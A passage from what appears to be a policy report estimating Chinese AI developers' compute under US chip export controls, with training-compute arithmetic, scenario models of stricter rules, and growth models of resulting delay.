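The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per active parameter for each training token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, happen when the model makes a prediction, and about four more happen when training corrects the model. Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed used for this arithmetic. The rest is lost while chips wait for data or for each other.

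*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the inputs for the larger model of the series, V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters and learned from 33 trillion tokens:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion = 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

The next step requires assuming a chip and a utilization rate. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses a peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H800 and a utilization rate of 15 to 35 percent. The table applies these figures to V4-Pro, as if DeepSeek had trained it on H800s.

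| Utilization | GPU-hours | Time on 2,048 H800s | Time on 10,000 H800s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 18.2 million | 370 days | 76 days |
| 25% | 10.9 million | 222 days | 45 days |
| 35% | 7.8 million | 158 days | 32 days |

DeepSeek's figures for V3 suggest which row to use. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3, which over the GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported is 35 percent of the chips' rated speed. If V4-Pro's training was equally efficient, it took about 7.8 million GPU-hours. The calculation doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used, because at that efficiency the old V3 cluster could have finished the run in a little over five months, and 4,000 smuggled B200s could have finished it in about one.

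The result is a lower bound on the laboratory's compute because it covers only one stage of one model. DeepSeek also pre-trained V4-Flash, which adds about a quarter to the figure. It then trained a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and combined them into one. The formula leaves out these later stages, as well as failed runs, experiments and serving users. It also omits the computation that compares tokens with each other, which grows with the length of the text.

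Experiments are by far the largest part of research compute that figures for final training runs leave out. Denain and Wu compared the estimated cost of two Chinese developers' final training runs with the research compute spending in the companies' stock-market filings. The runs made up 12.3 percent of that spending at Zhipu (now Z.ai) and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. An earlier estimate for OpenAI was 9.6 percent. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and falls to about 12 percent without it.

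If DeepSeek's share was between those of Zhipu and MiniMax, the two V4 models required 43 to 80 million GPU-hours of research compute in total, enough to keep 5,000 to 9,000 H800s busy for a year. This range is compatible with Liang's account of a fleet below 10,000 before spring 2026. However, the shares come from other companies and measure spending rather than operations, and chips usually do less arithmetic per dollar in experiments than in a final run.

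### Figures for the other developers

There appears to be no public total for the chip fleets of ByteDance, Alibaba or Tencent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), which estimates how much compute individual developers own or rent, so far covers only five, all American. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* says the three Chinese companies are believed to have large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips but gives no numbers.

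Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is nearly as hard to assess. Its technical report shows that it trained Kimi K2 on H800s, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *黃仁勳辭職風波加劇不確定性 中國AI大模型迎至暗時刻？*. For the newer K3, Moonshot has disclosed 104 billion active parameters but not the amount of training text. Cunningham assumes 35 trillion tokens, the amount the delivery company Meituan used for its own model, and arrives at 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The formula gives 2.2 × 10²⁵ with those inputs, but this difference is much smaller than the uncertainty about the amount of training text.

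For Zhipu and MiniMax, the table converts spending into chips at the $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour that Denain and Wu assume.

| Developer | Best available figure | What it covers | Type of source and date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | About 20,000 H-series equivalents | Whole fleet | Unconfirmed minutes, May 2026 |
| ByteDance | No total | Reports name only individual clusters, mostly abroad | Press reports, 2025 and 2026 |
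| Alibaba | No total; its subsidiary T-Head has made 470,000 chips (70,500 H100e) | Production, including chips for other users | Outside count, April 2026 |
| Tencent | No total; 15,000 B200s (37,500 H100e) | One rental contract in Japan | Report on a deal of December 2025 |
| Moonshot | No total; about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations for Kimi K3 | One pre-training run | Outside estimate with an assumed token count, 2026 |
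| Zhipu (Z.ai) | $216 million, or 8,200 to 16,400 H800s for a year | Research compute from outside suppliers | Stock-market filing, July 2024 to June 2025 |
| MiniMax | $141 million, or 5,400 to 10,700 H800s for a year | Research compute, all rented | Stock-market filing, October 2024 to September 2025 |
| Meituan | More than 50,000 Chinese chips | Cluster that trained LongCat 2.0 | Company statement, June 2026 |

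The two filings are the most reliable entries because a company that misstates its spending to investors risks legal trouble. They are also the oldest and end before the fundraising and price changes of 2026. Zhipu's figure excludes the chips it owns.

Meituan's cluster shows how much more hardware a developer needs when it uses older Chinese chips. LongCat 2.0 required about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations, about the same as V4-Pro. Cunningham estimates that it took 1.7 million chip-days, or 41 million chip-hours, about five times the 7.8 million H800-hours calculated above for V4-Pro. He infers from the chips' limited memory that they were similar to Huawei's 910B. ChinaTalk counts a 910B as a third of an H100, but on this evidence its usable speed in training is closer to a fifth. But Cunningham's estimate includes time lost to breakdowns, and the V4-Pro figure assumes that DeepSeek kept its chips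 as busy as it had for V3.

Job advertisements offer some indirect evidence of which chips developers use. Epoch AI read more than 1,600 postings from six Chinese developers, including ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot, and found that the developers still relied on Nvidia while exploring Chinese alternatives.

### What executives say about shortage

In 2024 Liang said that the bans on chip shipments were DeepSeek's problem and that money never had been. In the 2026 minutes he goes much further and attributes every difference between Chinese and American AI, including differences in talent and applications, to computing power.

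Liang was speaking to investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round, and their money might relieve a compute shortage. He also had reason to tell them the gap was not his team's fault. But he evidently didn't intend the remarks for the public, since Bloomberg reported that he paused a further round after they leaked. Parts of the transcript contradict the sweeping claim. Asked about the later stages of training, Liang said the gap was mainly in high-quality labeled data, and that neither money nor chips limited how fast DeepSeek could expand that work.

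Liang said that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model with 800 billion active parameters, which he considered the scale of the largest American ones, even if it spent all its new funding on compute. OKDiario reports his estimate that this would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The funding round raised $7.4 billion, or $148,000 per chip, while Tencent's contract in Japan cost about $80,000 per B200. Liang's claim therefore holds only if DeepSeek had to pay something like gray-market prices for newer chips, or if he was including the cost of experiments before the final run.

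After BIS issued its remote-access rule in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the next generation of the company's Hunyuan model could take longer to develop and that the rule "sets everyone back in China," according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. A day later Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might reduce its long-term target for data centers. Both men were addressing shareholders, who can hold them to account for false statements. But a foreign rule is also a convenient explanation for a late model, and neither man quantified the rule's effect in chips or months.

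Wu was also promoting Alibaba's chips. He said on the same occasion that Alibaba was already training its next Qwen model on T-Head's chips, though OhmyNews notes that the company has not disclosed the scale or results. T-Head plans to start mass production of a new chip in early 2027, so Alibaba benefits if customers believe its chips can replace Nvidia's. Executives promoting a model also tend to play down any handicap. In June, for example, when Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable model in early 2027, Zhipu's Tang Jie answered that it would not take that long.

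Companies' actions are often better evidence than their statements. On November 16 DeepSeek limited how much its free users could do, citing a lack of computing power. Companies have reason to avoid turning users away, which makes the shortage credible. But a free service attracts more demand than a paid one, and DeepSeek was moving compute to its paying customers. Many users responded by asking DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to charge them. The limits show that DeepSeek had too few chips to meet demand for a free service, but not that it was unable to buy more.

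### Money or chips

A stricter rule would affect a developer differently depending on whether it lacks money or chips. A developer that has money but can't find enough chips to buy loses compute directly when a rule closes a source of supply. One that is short of money loses compute mainly because the remaining chips become more expensive.

Chinese developers earn little from AI. The summary of an October 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading companies at about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. Lianhe Zaobao collects several more figures:

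- Zhipu lost 2 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, and MiniMax lost $358 million.
- ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had 419 million monthly users but brought in less than a million yuan a day, which is under one yuan per user per year.
- Only 9.8 percent of the Chinese AI users in a Tencent survey had ever paid for an AI tool.
- The research firm Rhodium Group found in September that China's cloud, data center and AI businesses did not generate enough cash to cover the investment they had planned.

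Money probably limited Zhipu and MiniMax more than chip supply did in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, at least 23 times as much as either company spent in its reporting year. Both Chinese companies relied mainly on rented compute and could presumably have rented more with more money. Smuggled chips also sold for little more than American prices in 2024, which is hard to explain if many buyers had money but could find no chips.

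ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent can pay for AI with revenue from advertising, shopping and games, so chips are more likely than money to limit them. Money still matters, though, and Rhodium questions how long these businesses can support AI that earns too little.

In 2026, DeepSeek seems to have gone from being limited by money to being limited by chip supply. It raised more than 50 billion yuan in its first outside round and about 100 billion in October, or roughly $22 billion in all. A tenth of that would pay for almost 70,000 H100e at the price in Tencent's contract, more than three times the fleet Liang described. Yet the company was still rationing compute in November. Part of the reason may be that chips take time to arrive after the money does. But a Maybank analyst cited by The Straits Times says that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest Chinese-made chips,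 and that SMIC's factories are running at 98 percent of capacity.

Liang's remarks about returns also suggest a chip shortage, though less clearly. Lianhe Zaobao reports him saying that Nvidia servers pay for themselves in about ten months, so DeepSeek should buy as many as it can at a reasonable price. A company that earned its money back that fast could borrow to buy more and would stop only when sellers ran out. But according to OKDiario, ten months is the payback period Liang aims for when he sets prices, not a measured return.

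The Chinese government also contributed to the shortage by holding up 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, 30 times DeepSeek's reported fleet. Executives who complain about scarce chips in China are therefore describing the combined effect of both governments' decisions. An estimate of what different US rules would have changed should count only the part of the shortage that the US government could have changed.

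## Scenario models: how much compute stricter rules would have removed

A scenario model starts with the compute Chinese developers obtained, subtracts what a stricter rule would have blocked, and adds back what buyers would have obtained by other means. The uncertainty comes from the inputs, above all the substitution rate (the share of blocked compute that buyers would have replaced), which nobody has measured well.

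### The baseline

ChinaTalk's count of the four routes provides the starting total.

| Route | Median, H100e | Range, H100e |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.84 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

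The range for the total comes from adding the four low ends and the four high ends separately. The true figure could reach either end only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If their errors are unrelated, the 90 percent range narrows to roughly 2.2 to 4 million. Using Epoch AI's median for smuggling (660,000) instead of ChinaTalk's would raise the total to about 3.05 million.

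ChinaTalk's separate estimate from workloads, whose author did not know the first result, has three steps:

Chips for serving models = 237,000 H100e at work ÷ 55% in use = 431,000

Chips for training = 298 million H100e-hours a year ÷ 2,336 hours per chip = 128,000

All chips = (431,000 + 128,000) ÷ 20% = 2.8 million

The largest part of the 237,000 is business use, at 50,000 H100e. ChinaTalk derived this from OpenAI's disclosures about its business customers, assuming that Chinese companies use about 40 percent as much as American ones. For the training figure, ChinaTalk started with the GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 and raised them by half because it suspects Chinese developers of understating their compute. The 2,336 hours come from assuming that a training chip runs four months a year at 80 percent utilization.

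The result depends mostly on the percentage used in the final division. With 10 percent instead of 20, the total is 5.6 million chips, and with 30 percent it is 1.9 million. ChinaTalk defines this percentage as the share of all chips ever purchased that are in use at a given moment. But the 559,000 chips it divides already include idle ones, because the first two steps allowed for them. About 271,000 chips are in use at an average moment, with 237,000 serving models and 34,000 training them. Dividing 271,000 by 20 percent gives only 1.4 million.

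The 2.8 million figure would be right if the 20 percent meant the share of chips in service at all, which would leave 80 percent of China's chips out of service. That share sounds extreme but has some support. Chris Miller's *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025) cites media reports that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips may be unused. Even so, the close match between the two ChinaTalk estimates only weakly confirms either one.

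A Chinese government speech, which a reader pointed out to ChinaTalk, gives another way to check ChinaTalk's estimate that chips inside China equal 1.8 million H100s. The speech put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). That equals 1.6 million H100s if officials counted 16-bit operations, which is fairly close to ChinaTalk's estimate, but only 0.8 million if they counted 8-bit operations.

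### Shares of world compute

Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from 5 to 14 percent, mostly because they count different chips.

| Published share | What it counts as Chinese | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Just over 5% (Epoch AI, April 2026) | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought by mainland companies | Smuggled chips, rented chips, smaller Chinese makers |
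| About 10% (Epoch AI, October 2026) | Chips that ended up in China since 2022, from customs and production records | Chips rented abroad |
| About an eighth (ChinaTalk, April 2026) | All four routes | Very small Chinese makers |

ChinaTalk's own figures come close to all three shares. Legal purchases and Huawei's production total 1.16 million H100e, or 6 percent of a world total of 20 million. Adding smuggled chips and those made by smaller Chinese companies brings this to 1.82 million, or 9 percent. Including rented chips brings it to 2.84 million, or 14 percent, which is closer to a seventh than an eighth.

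The match with the 10 percent figure may be partly luck, since Epoch AI used a different method and later data. The 20 million figure is also slightly too small for this comparison, because Epoch AI tracks only Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and its data begin in 2022 for Nvidia and later for the others. ChinaTalk's Chinese total includes chips from Alibaba and Cambricon, and A100s sold before 2022.

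The share to use depends on the rule. An export rule affects chips that physically enter China, so the relevant share is 9 or 10 percent. For a rule on remote access, the relevant share is 14 percent.

### The formula and five cases

The counterfactual total for any stricter rule is:

Counterfactual compute = observed compute − (1 − s) × sum over routes of (share denied × amount obtained)

Here s is the substitution rate, the share of blocked compute that buyers replace. A rule removes everything it blocks if s is 0 and nothing if s is 1. Suppose officials had stopped half of all smuggling and buyers had replaced half of what they lost. The rule would have blocked 226,000 of the 452,000 smuggled H100e and, after substitution, removed 113,000. China's total would have been 2.73 million H100e instead of 2.84 million.

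The table applies the formula to five stricter rules, using ChinaTalk's medians.

| Case | Removed if s = 0 | Range if s = 0 | Removed if s = 0.5 | Share of 2.84 million if s = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No A800 or H800 sales | 155,000 | 132,000 to 190,000 | 77,000 | 5% |
| No H20 or MI308X sales | 245,000 | 209,000 to 302,000 | 123,000 | 9% |
| Half as much smuggling | 226,000 | 97,000 to 673,000 | 113,000 | 8% |
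| No TSMC dies for Huawei | 499,000 | 310,000 to 701,000 | 250,000 | 18% |
| No remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 513,000 | 36% |

The ranges in the first two rows are probably too wide, because they use the same percentage error as ChinaTalk's range for all legal purchases, and most of that error comes from the A100. For the H20 case, the choice of unit matters more than the range. Measured by capacity to serve models, the lost H20s would match about 1.8 million H100s, which would probably make this the largest of the five cases.

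The case without TSMC dies assumes that Huawei could not have made any 910Cs, the chip in which engineers found those dies. The high end assumes that it could not have made any Ascends at all. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) supports a figure toward the high end. It puts Huawei's order at 2.9 million TSMC dies, a million more than all the Ascends in ChinaTalk's count would need. It also reports that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip found TSMC dies and Korean memory.

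Huawei would also have struggled to replace the dies. IFP cites estimates that only 5 to 20 percent of China's Ascend dies work, compared with a likely 60 to 80 percent of Nvidia's Blackwell dies. A substitution rate of 0.5 is therefore probably too high in this case.

Closing remote access has by far the largest effect, but the amount of compute Chinese companies rented is also the least certain of the totals. Closing it would remove a quarter of China's compute if they rented 600,000 H100e, and half if they rented 1.8 million. The BIS rule of November 2026 would remove less than the table shows, because it exempts small-scale renting, leaves American data centers open and allows licenses for existing contracts.

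The investment bank Jefferies's estimate of Nvidia's losses from the November rule gives some idea of how the rule could affect future purchases. Jefferies forecast that Nvidia would lose $44 billion to $62 billion in data center revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA. At about $17,000 per H100e, based on IFP's average Blackwell price, that revenue would correspond to 2.6 to 3.6 million H100e, more than twice the total ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies were renting. Some of those chips would have served customers outside China, however, because the rule also requires licenses for other shipments to Southeast Asia. Nvidia's Colette Kress said the rule would not reduce the company's revenue at all because other buyers were waiting, but Chinese companies would still lose access to the chips in that case.

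The five cases add up to 2.15 million H100e (three-quarters of China's total) with no substitution, and half that at s = 0.5. But a rate of 0.5 makes little sense when every route closes at once, because a company that could not buy H20s might have rented chips in Malaysia or bought smuggled ones, and the combined rules would block most of that too. Several rules together would therefore remove more than the separate estimates at s = 0.5 suggest.

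### Why the date matters

By the end of 2023, China had legally bought about 218,000 H100e of foreign chips, and the A800 and H800 accounted for 71 percent of that. These two models make up only 5 percent of ChinaTalk's total for 2026. Barring them from the start would have removed most of the good chips Chinese developers had at the end of 2023, but would have barely changed the 2026 total.

Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. A rule that removes 155,000 H100e therefore removes a much smaller share of new supply if it takes effect two years later.

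National shares also don't show how the chips were used. ChinaTalk's workload estimate says that only 128,000 H100e were set aside for training, and suggests that developers use their best chips for this work, including H800s and smuggled Blackwells. If developers had not replaced the lost chips, either banning both the A800 and the H800 or halving smuggling would have removed more compute than all the chips set aside for training provided. Developers could have moved other chips from serving to training, but these would have been slower chips, such as H20s and Ascends.

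A new study described in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest they were trained on Blackwells. The patterns don't show which rule would have prevented this training, because a Blackwell rented in Malaysia would presumably leave the same patterns as one smuggled into China.

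### Estimating the substitution rate

The best natural experiment is the H20 restriction of April 2025, which abruptly stopped legal sales. The Financial Times reported on what smugglers sold over the next three months. Comparing the smuggled chips with the H20s that Nvidia would otherwise have sold gives a rough value for s. The table estimates those lost sales from H20 sales in the last quarter before the restriction.

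| Unit | Reported smuggling, three months from April 2025 | H20 sales, previous quarter | Implied s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 24,000 | 400,000 | 0.06 |
| Dollars | $1 billion | $4.6 billion | 0.22 |
| H100e | 44,000 | 60,000 | 0.73 |

The three answers differ so much because buyers replaced many slow chips with a few fast ones. Smuggled chips may have replaced almost three-quarters of the loss for training, where arithmetic speed matters most. They replaced far less of the loss for serving models, where the replacement rate would be only 0.18 even if each smuggled chip did the work of three H20s.

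These rates are rough, partly because not all of the $1 billion was a response to the restriction. Epoch AI modeled smuggling at about 52,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2024, before any restriction on the H20. Counting only the additional smuggling would lower s, possibly by a lot.

Accounting for other omissions would raise the estimate. Reporters presumably missed some sales, and the comparison leaves out buyers who turned to Huawei or rented chips abroad. Three months is also a short time to arrange a new supply. But some H20 buyers had stockpiles or expected the restriction to end, as it soon did, so they had no immediate need for replacements.

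A range of 0.2 to 0.7 seems reasonable for training compute. With that range, never selling the H20 and MI308X would have removed between 74,000 and 196,000 H100e. The 0.5 in the table of cases is a convenient middle value, not a measurement.

The rate also depends on the route. Developers can easily replace one rental with another as long as some countries still allow it. Chinese chips are a poor substitute in the short run because SMIC's factories are almost full. Idle chips could also be a substitute, if the reports of 80 percent going unused are even partly accurate. But Miller explains that many of China's medium-sized data centers seem too unstable to serve models at scale, and that state-owned companies have often run them badly, so developers couldn't simply move their work there.

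### When Beijing refuses the chips

The formula subtracts from what China obtained, not from what US rules allowed, which makes a great difference for the H200. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on April 22, 2026, that Nvidia's H200 sales to China were still at zero, and that he blamed Beijing for not letting companies buy the chip. The newsletter also describes a January 2026 Chinese directive telling customs agents to block the chip.

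In July, Beijing was reportedly preparing to relent and allow limited purchases. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while China continued to pursue self-sufficiency. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the United States had apparently licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but that China required most of them to stay outside the mainland.

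If all ten licensed companies had that allowance, US rules permitted up to a million H200s. Several companies received about 10,000 each. If "several" means five, a complete US ban would have removed 50,000 H100e from the mainland, less than 2 percent of ChinaTalk's total. The ban would have removed more compute if Chinese companies were running the remaining chips in data centers elsewhere, but the 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong were not yet in use.

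This calculation treats China's import policy as fixed, though it may depend on what the US does. The Council on Foreign Relations judged that China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips. In that case, a firm US ban might have led China to accept whatever weaker chips remained on offer. If China limits imports to protect its own chipmakers, a US ban mostly duplicates those limits. The small deliveries in August fit the second explanation better, because China held back most of the H200s even after the US had approved them, and the H200 is much better than the H20.

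### Models of looser rules: the B30A and the H200

The same arithmetic can show how much compute looser rules would add. In October 2025, IFP modeled sales of the B30A, a version of the flagship B300 that Nvidia planned for China. The B30A would have had half the B300's performance at about half the price, so buyers could have matched a B300 cluster with twice as many chips. IFP estimated that such a cluster would cost about 20 percent more than the B300 cluster.

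The model compares the compute that each country would acquire in 2026:

US lead = 75% of US-designed chips not sold to China ÷ (Chinese production + US-designed chips reaching China)

The other 25 percent of US-designed chips goes to American partners. IFP assumed that US companies would produce the equivalent of 26.1 million H100s and Chinese companies about 630,000. Each scenario has two versions, one in which manufacturers make extra chips for China and one in which they are already at full capacity, so every chip for China leaves one fewer for everyone else. The amounts the table shows reaching China follow from IFP's assumptions.

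| Scenario for 2026 | US chips reaching China, H100e | US lead with extra production | US lead at full capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban, no smuggling | 0 | 31 times | 31 times |
| Ban, with smuggling | 1.0 million | 11.7 times | 11.2 times |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.3 million | 4.0 times | 3.3 times |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 7.4 million | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
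| China buys 45% of all US companies' planned output | 11.7 million | 1.6 times | China leads 1.1 times |

In IFP's model, stopping all smuggling nearly triples the US lead because Chinese production is so small. The size of this effect depends on the assumption that 4 percent of US output would otherwise reach China illegally. IFP calculated that share from CNAS's median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, then applied it to the larger US production of 2026. But CNAS gave a range of 17,000 to 772,000 chips. Across that range, the model gives a US lead of between 3 and 26 times under a ban with smuggling. At the high end of the smuggling range, smuggling alone would shrink the lead more than the extra production in the 26 percent scenario does.

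The model also keeps Chinese production the same in every scenario, so it doesn't account for buyers switching to Chinese chips. It leaves out remote access and the chips both countries already have, and it assumes Beijing would accept millions of American chips. IFP expected Chinese import restrictions to be short-lived or limited, but a year later Beijing was still holding back most H200s. Trump never approved the B30A, so events in 2026 came closest to the scenario of a ban with smuggling.

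The Council on Foreign Relations assumed three million H200s for 2026, which would have exceeded all the compute that ChinaTalk counts for the four routes together. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance had split them equally, each company would have received 750,000 chips, almost three times as many as in the largest data center then running. Nvidia's actual licensed sales in the quarter to October 2026 were at most 109,000 H200s, under 4 percent of the assumed number.

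The Council's forecasts of Chinese production were more accurate. It forecast that Huawei would make 400,000 chips in 2025 in its main case and 800,000 in its high case, which it called very aggressive. Epoch AI's later estimate for that year is also about 800,000, although a quarter of those were the weaker 910B. For 2026, Epoch AI expects 1.5 million, halfway between the Council's two cases. Even in the high case, Huawei would produce only about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, so the higher output barely changes the Council's conclusion that Huawei is far behind.

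### SMIC without tool controls

Controls on chipmaking tools work more slowly than controls on chips, and their effect is harder to include in the formula. Miller's AI Frontiers article considers what would have happened without the tool controls. SMIC was due to receive its first extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in 2019, but the Dutch government blocked the sale under American pressure. These machines print the finest circuits and cost more than $100 million each, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them.

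Miller thinks that SMIC would otherwise have bought many more EUV machines, with help from state investment. It would probably have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC, ahead of Samsung and Intel, rather than the marginal producer it became. Western companies would then have expected lower profits and invested less. China's main memory maker, CXMT, would also have found it easier to make HBM.

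The first step in this account is well supported, since the order existed and the Dutch government stopped it. The rest depends on SMIC mastering machines that Intel and Samsung found difficult. Miller gives no chip counts, so the scenario can't be compared directly with the five cases. But if SMIC had reached a modest fraction of TSMC's output, the effect would have been larger than in any of those cases. IFP estimates that the United States and its partners have 35 to 38 times China's capacity for advanced processor dies, adjusted for quality. Doubling China's capacity would have closed only a small part of that gap, but it could have added hundreds of thousands of H100e a year if Huawei could also have obtained enough memory.

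### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Critics of the controls argue that substitution grows over time. If Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they buy from Huawei, and Huawei uses the money and experience to improve. In the long run, s could exceed 1, meaning the controls would leave China with more compute than it would have had without them.

*The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, points to Huawei's recovery. The United States cut Huawei off from American technology in 2019, but by 2024 the company was selling new products with advanced chips that SMIC reportedly made. In *China's AI chip swarm hits mass scale*, Liang and Li also conclude from shipment data that the controls are accelerating the move to Chinese AI chips. Eye on China puts China's self-sufficiency in AI chips at 41 percent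 in 2025, up from less than 10 percent in 2020.

A rising self-sufficiency rate is weak evidence because it can rise even when Chinese factories make no more chips. If they make 40 chips and buyers import 60, the rate is 40 percent. If a new rule then halves imports, the rate rises to 57 percent, although the country has 30 fewer chips. Absolute production is the better measure. It grew, but much of Huawei's growth relied on TSMC's dies and Korean memory.

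Defenders of the controls also dispute that the controls caused China's push for self-sufficiency. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) and Asia Society argue that the push, which Asia Society dates to 2014, began before the controls. China had already spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it. Both organizations argue that the controls made the effort harder by withholding lithography tools, HBM and design software. Asia Society cites an estimate that SMIC's most advanced process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent.

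CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* warns against drawing conclusions from anecdotes, using solar panels and electric cars as examples. Chinese companies came to dominate or challenge both industries without export controls to push them. The controls therefore didn't necessarily cause Chinese progress after 2019, and Chinese chipmakers might have advanced faster without them.

Both sides' arguments depend on whether Huawei lacks customers or production capacity. More customers would help Huawei grow if it had spare capacity. But its buyers already wait more than a year, and its output depends on the supply of memory and working dies, so extra demand can't quickly lead to more chips.

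Never selling the H20 and MI308X would have denied China 245,000 H100e. To make up for that, Chinese makers would have had to produce 27 percent more than ChinaTalk's figure of 904,000 H100e over the same period. They were short of HBM and advanced tools for much of that time, so an increase of that size seems unlikely.

It is easier to imagine chip restrictions helping Chinese chipmakers over ten years. Extra revenue could pay for new factories, and DeepSeek and Alibaba now have reasons to help fix Chinese chips' software that they would not have had with plenty of H100s. This objection is therefore strongest against a policy that restricts chips but leaves chipmaking tools available. IFP recommends closing what it sees as the main remaining gap, which is that ASML can still sell older immersion lithography machines to most Chinese buyers. These machines can make the dies for AI chips, and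 China has no commercial equivalent.

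## Growth models: converting lost compute into months of delay

A developer that loses half its chips can still train models, but it reaches each level of capability later than it otherwise would. The delay is the time it needs to regain the lost compute, so it depends on both the size of the loss and how fast the developer's compute grows.

### The basic formula

A developer that loses compute has to regain effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms and data. If new methods let the developer reach the same capability with a third of the compute, its effective compute triples without any new chips.

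Suppose effective compute starts at E and grows by a factor g every year, so that it reaches E × g^t after t years. A stricter rule leaves the developer with only a share r of that amount. The developer reaches the original level d years late, when:

r × E × g^(t + d) = E × g^t

Solving for d gives the delay:

Delay in years = ln(1 ÷ r) ÷ ln(g) = ln(observed compute ÷ counterfactual compute) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor of effective compute)

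The table shows the delay in months for three levels of compute loss. The smallest, 37 percent, is roughly what China would have lost without remote access if buyers had replaced none of that compute.

| Loss of compute | Growth of 5 times a year | Growth of 15 times a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 37% | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Half | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| Four-fifths | 12.0 | 7.1 |

The growth factor of 5 covers only physical compute, while the factor of 15 also includes a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. Because the formula uses logarithms, delay rises slowly with the size of the loss. A developer left with a fifth of its compute is delayed a little more than twice as long as one left with half.

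The formula relies on four assumptions:

- Capability depends only on effective compute.
- Growth is steady, and equally fast under both rules.
- The developer loses the same share of its compute for training as it does overall.
- Efficiency improves at the same pace however much compute the developer has.

The last of these is the most doubtful, and dropping it can triple the delay.

### Growth rates for Chinese developers

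Fivefold growth a year is too fast for Chinese developers today. There appears to be no published growth rate for their compute, but several figures suggest about 2.5 times a year, the rate Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives for AI chips sold worldwide. The compute used in DeepSeek's largest pre-training run roughly tripled in the sixteen months between V3 and V4-Pro, or 2.2 times a year.

ChinaTalk's total of 2.84 million H100e is also 13 times what China had bought legally by the end of 2023. This implies growth of 3 to 3.6 times a year, depending on whether the total describes the end of 2025 or April 2026. True growth was slower, because the 2023 figure leaves out Chinese-made, smuggled and rented chips.

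Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a weak guess that the compute gap between American and Chinese developers has changed little. If so, Chinese growth is also near the world rate. But the paper forecasts that the gap will widen over the next few years, so 2.5 may soon be too high.

### How fast efficiency improves

Most estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from about 3 to 60 times. *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, still cited the full range in August 2026.

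The lowest figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to data on language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about three a year. With updated data, the 95 percent range is a factor of 1.5 to 64 a year.

Epoch AI's researchers published a higher estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* in December 2025. The paper combines many tests into one capability scale and checks its estimates by looking for models that matched earlier ones with less compute. Its main method gives a gain of 6 times a year, and two alternative methods give 10 and 20 times.

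The highest estimate, also from December 2025, is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. For each of a dozen benchmark scores, MIRI identified the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to estimate how fast the minimum compute fell. The median rate was a 16-fold drop per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

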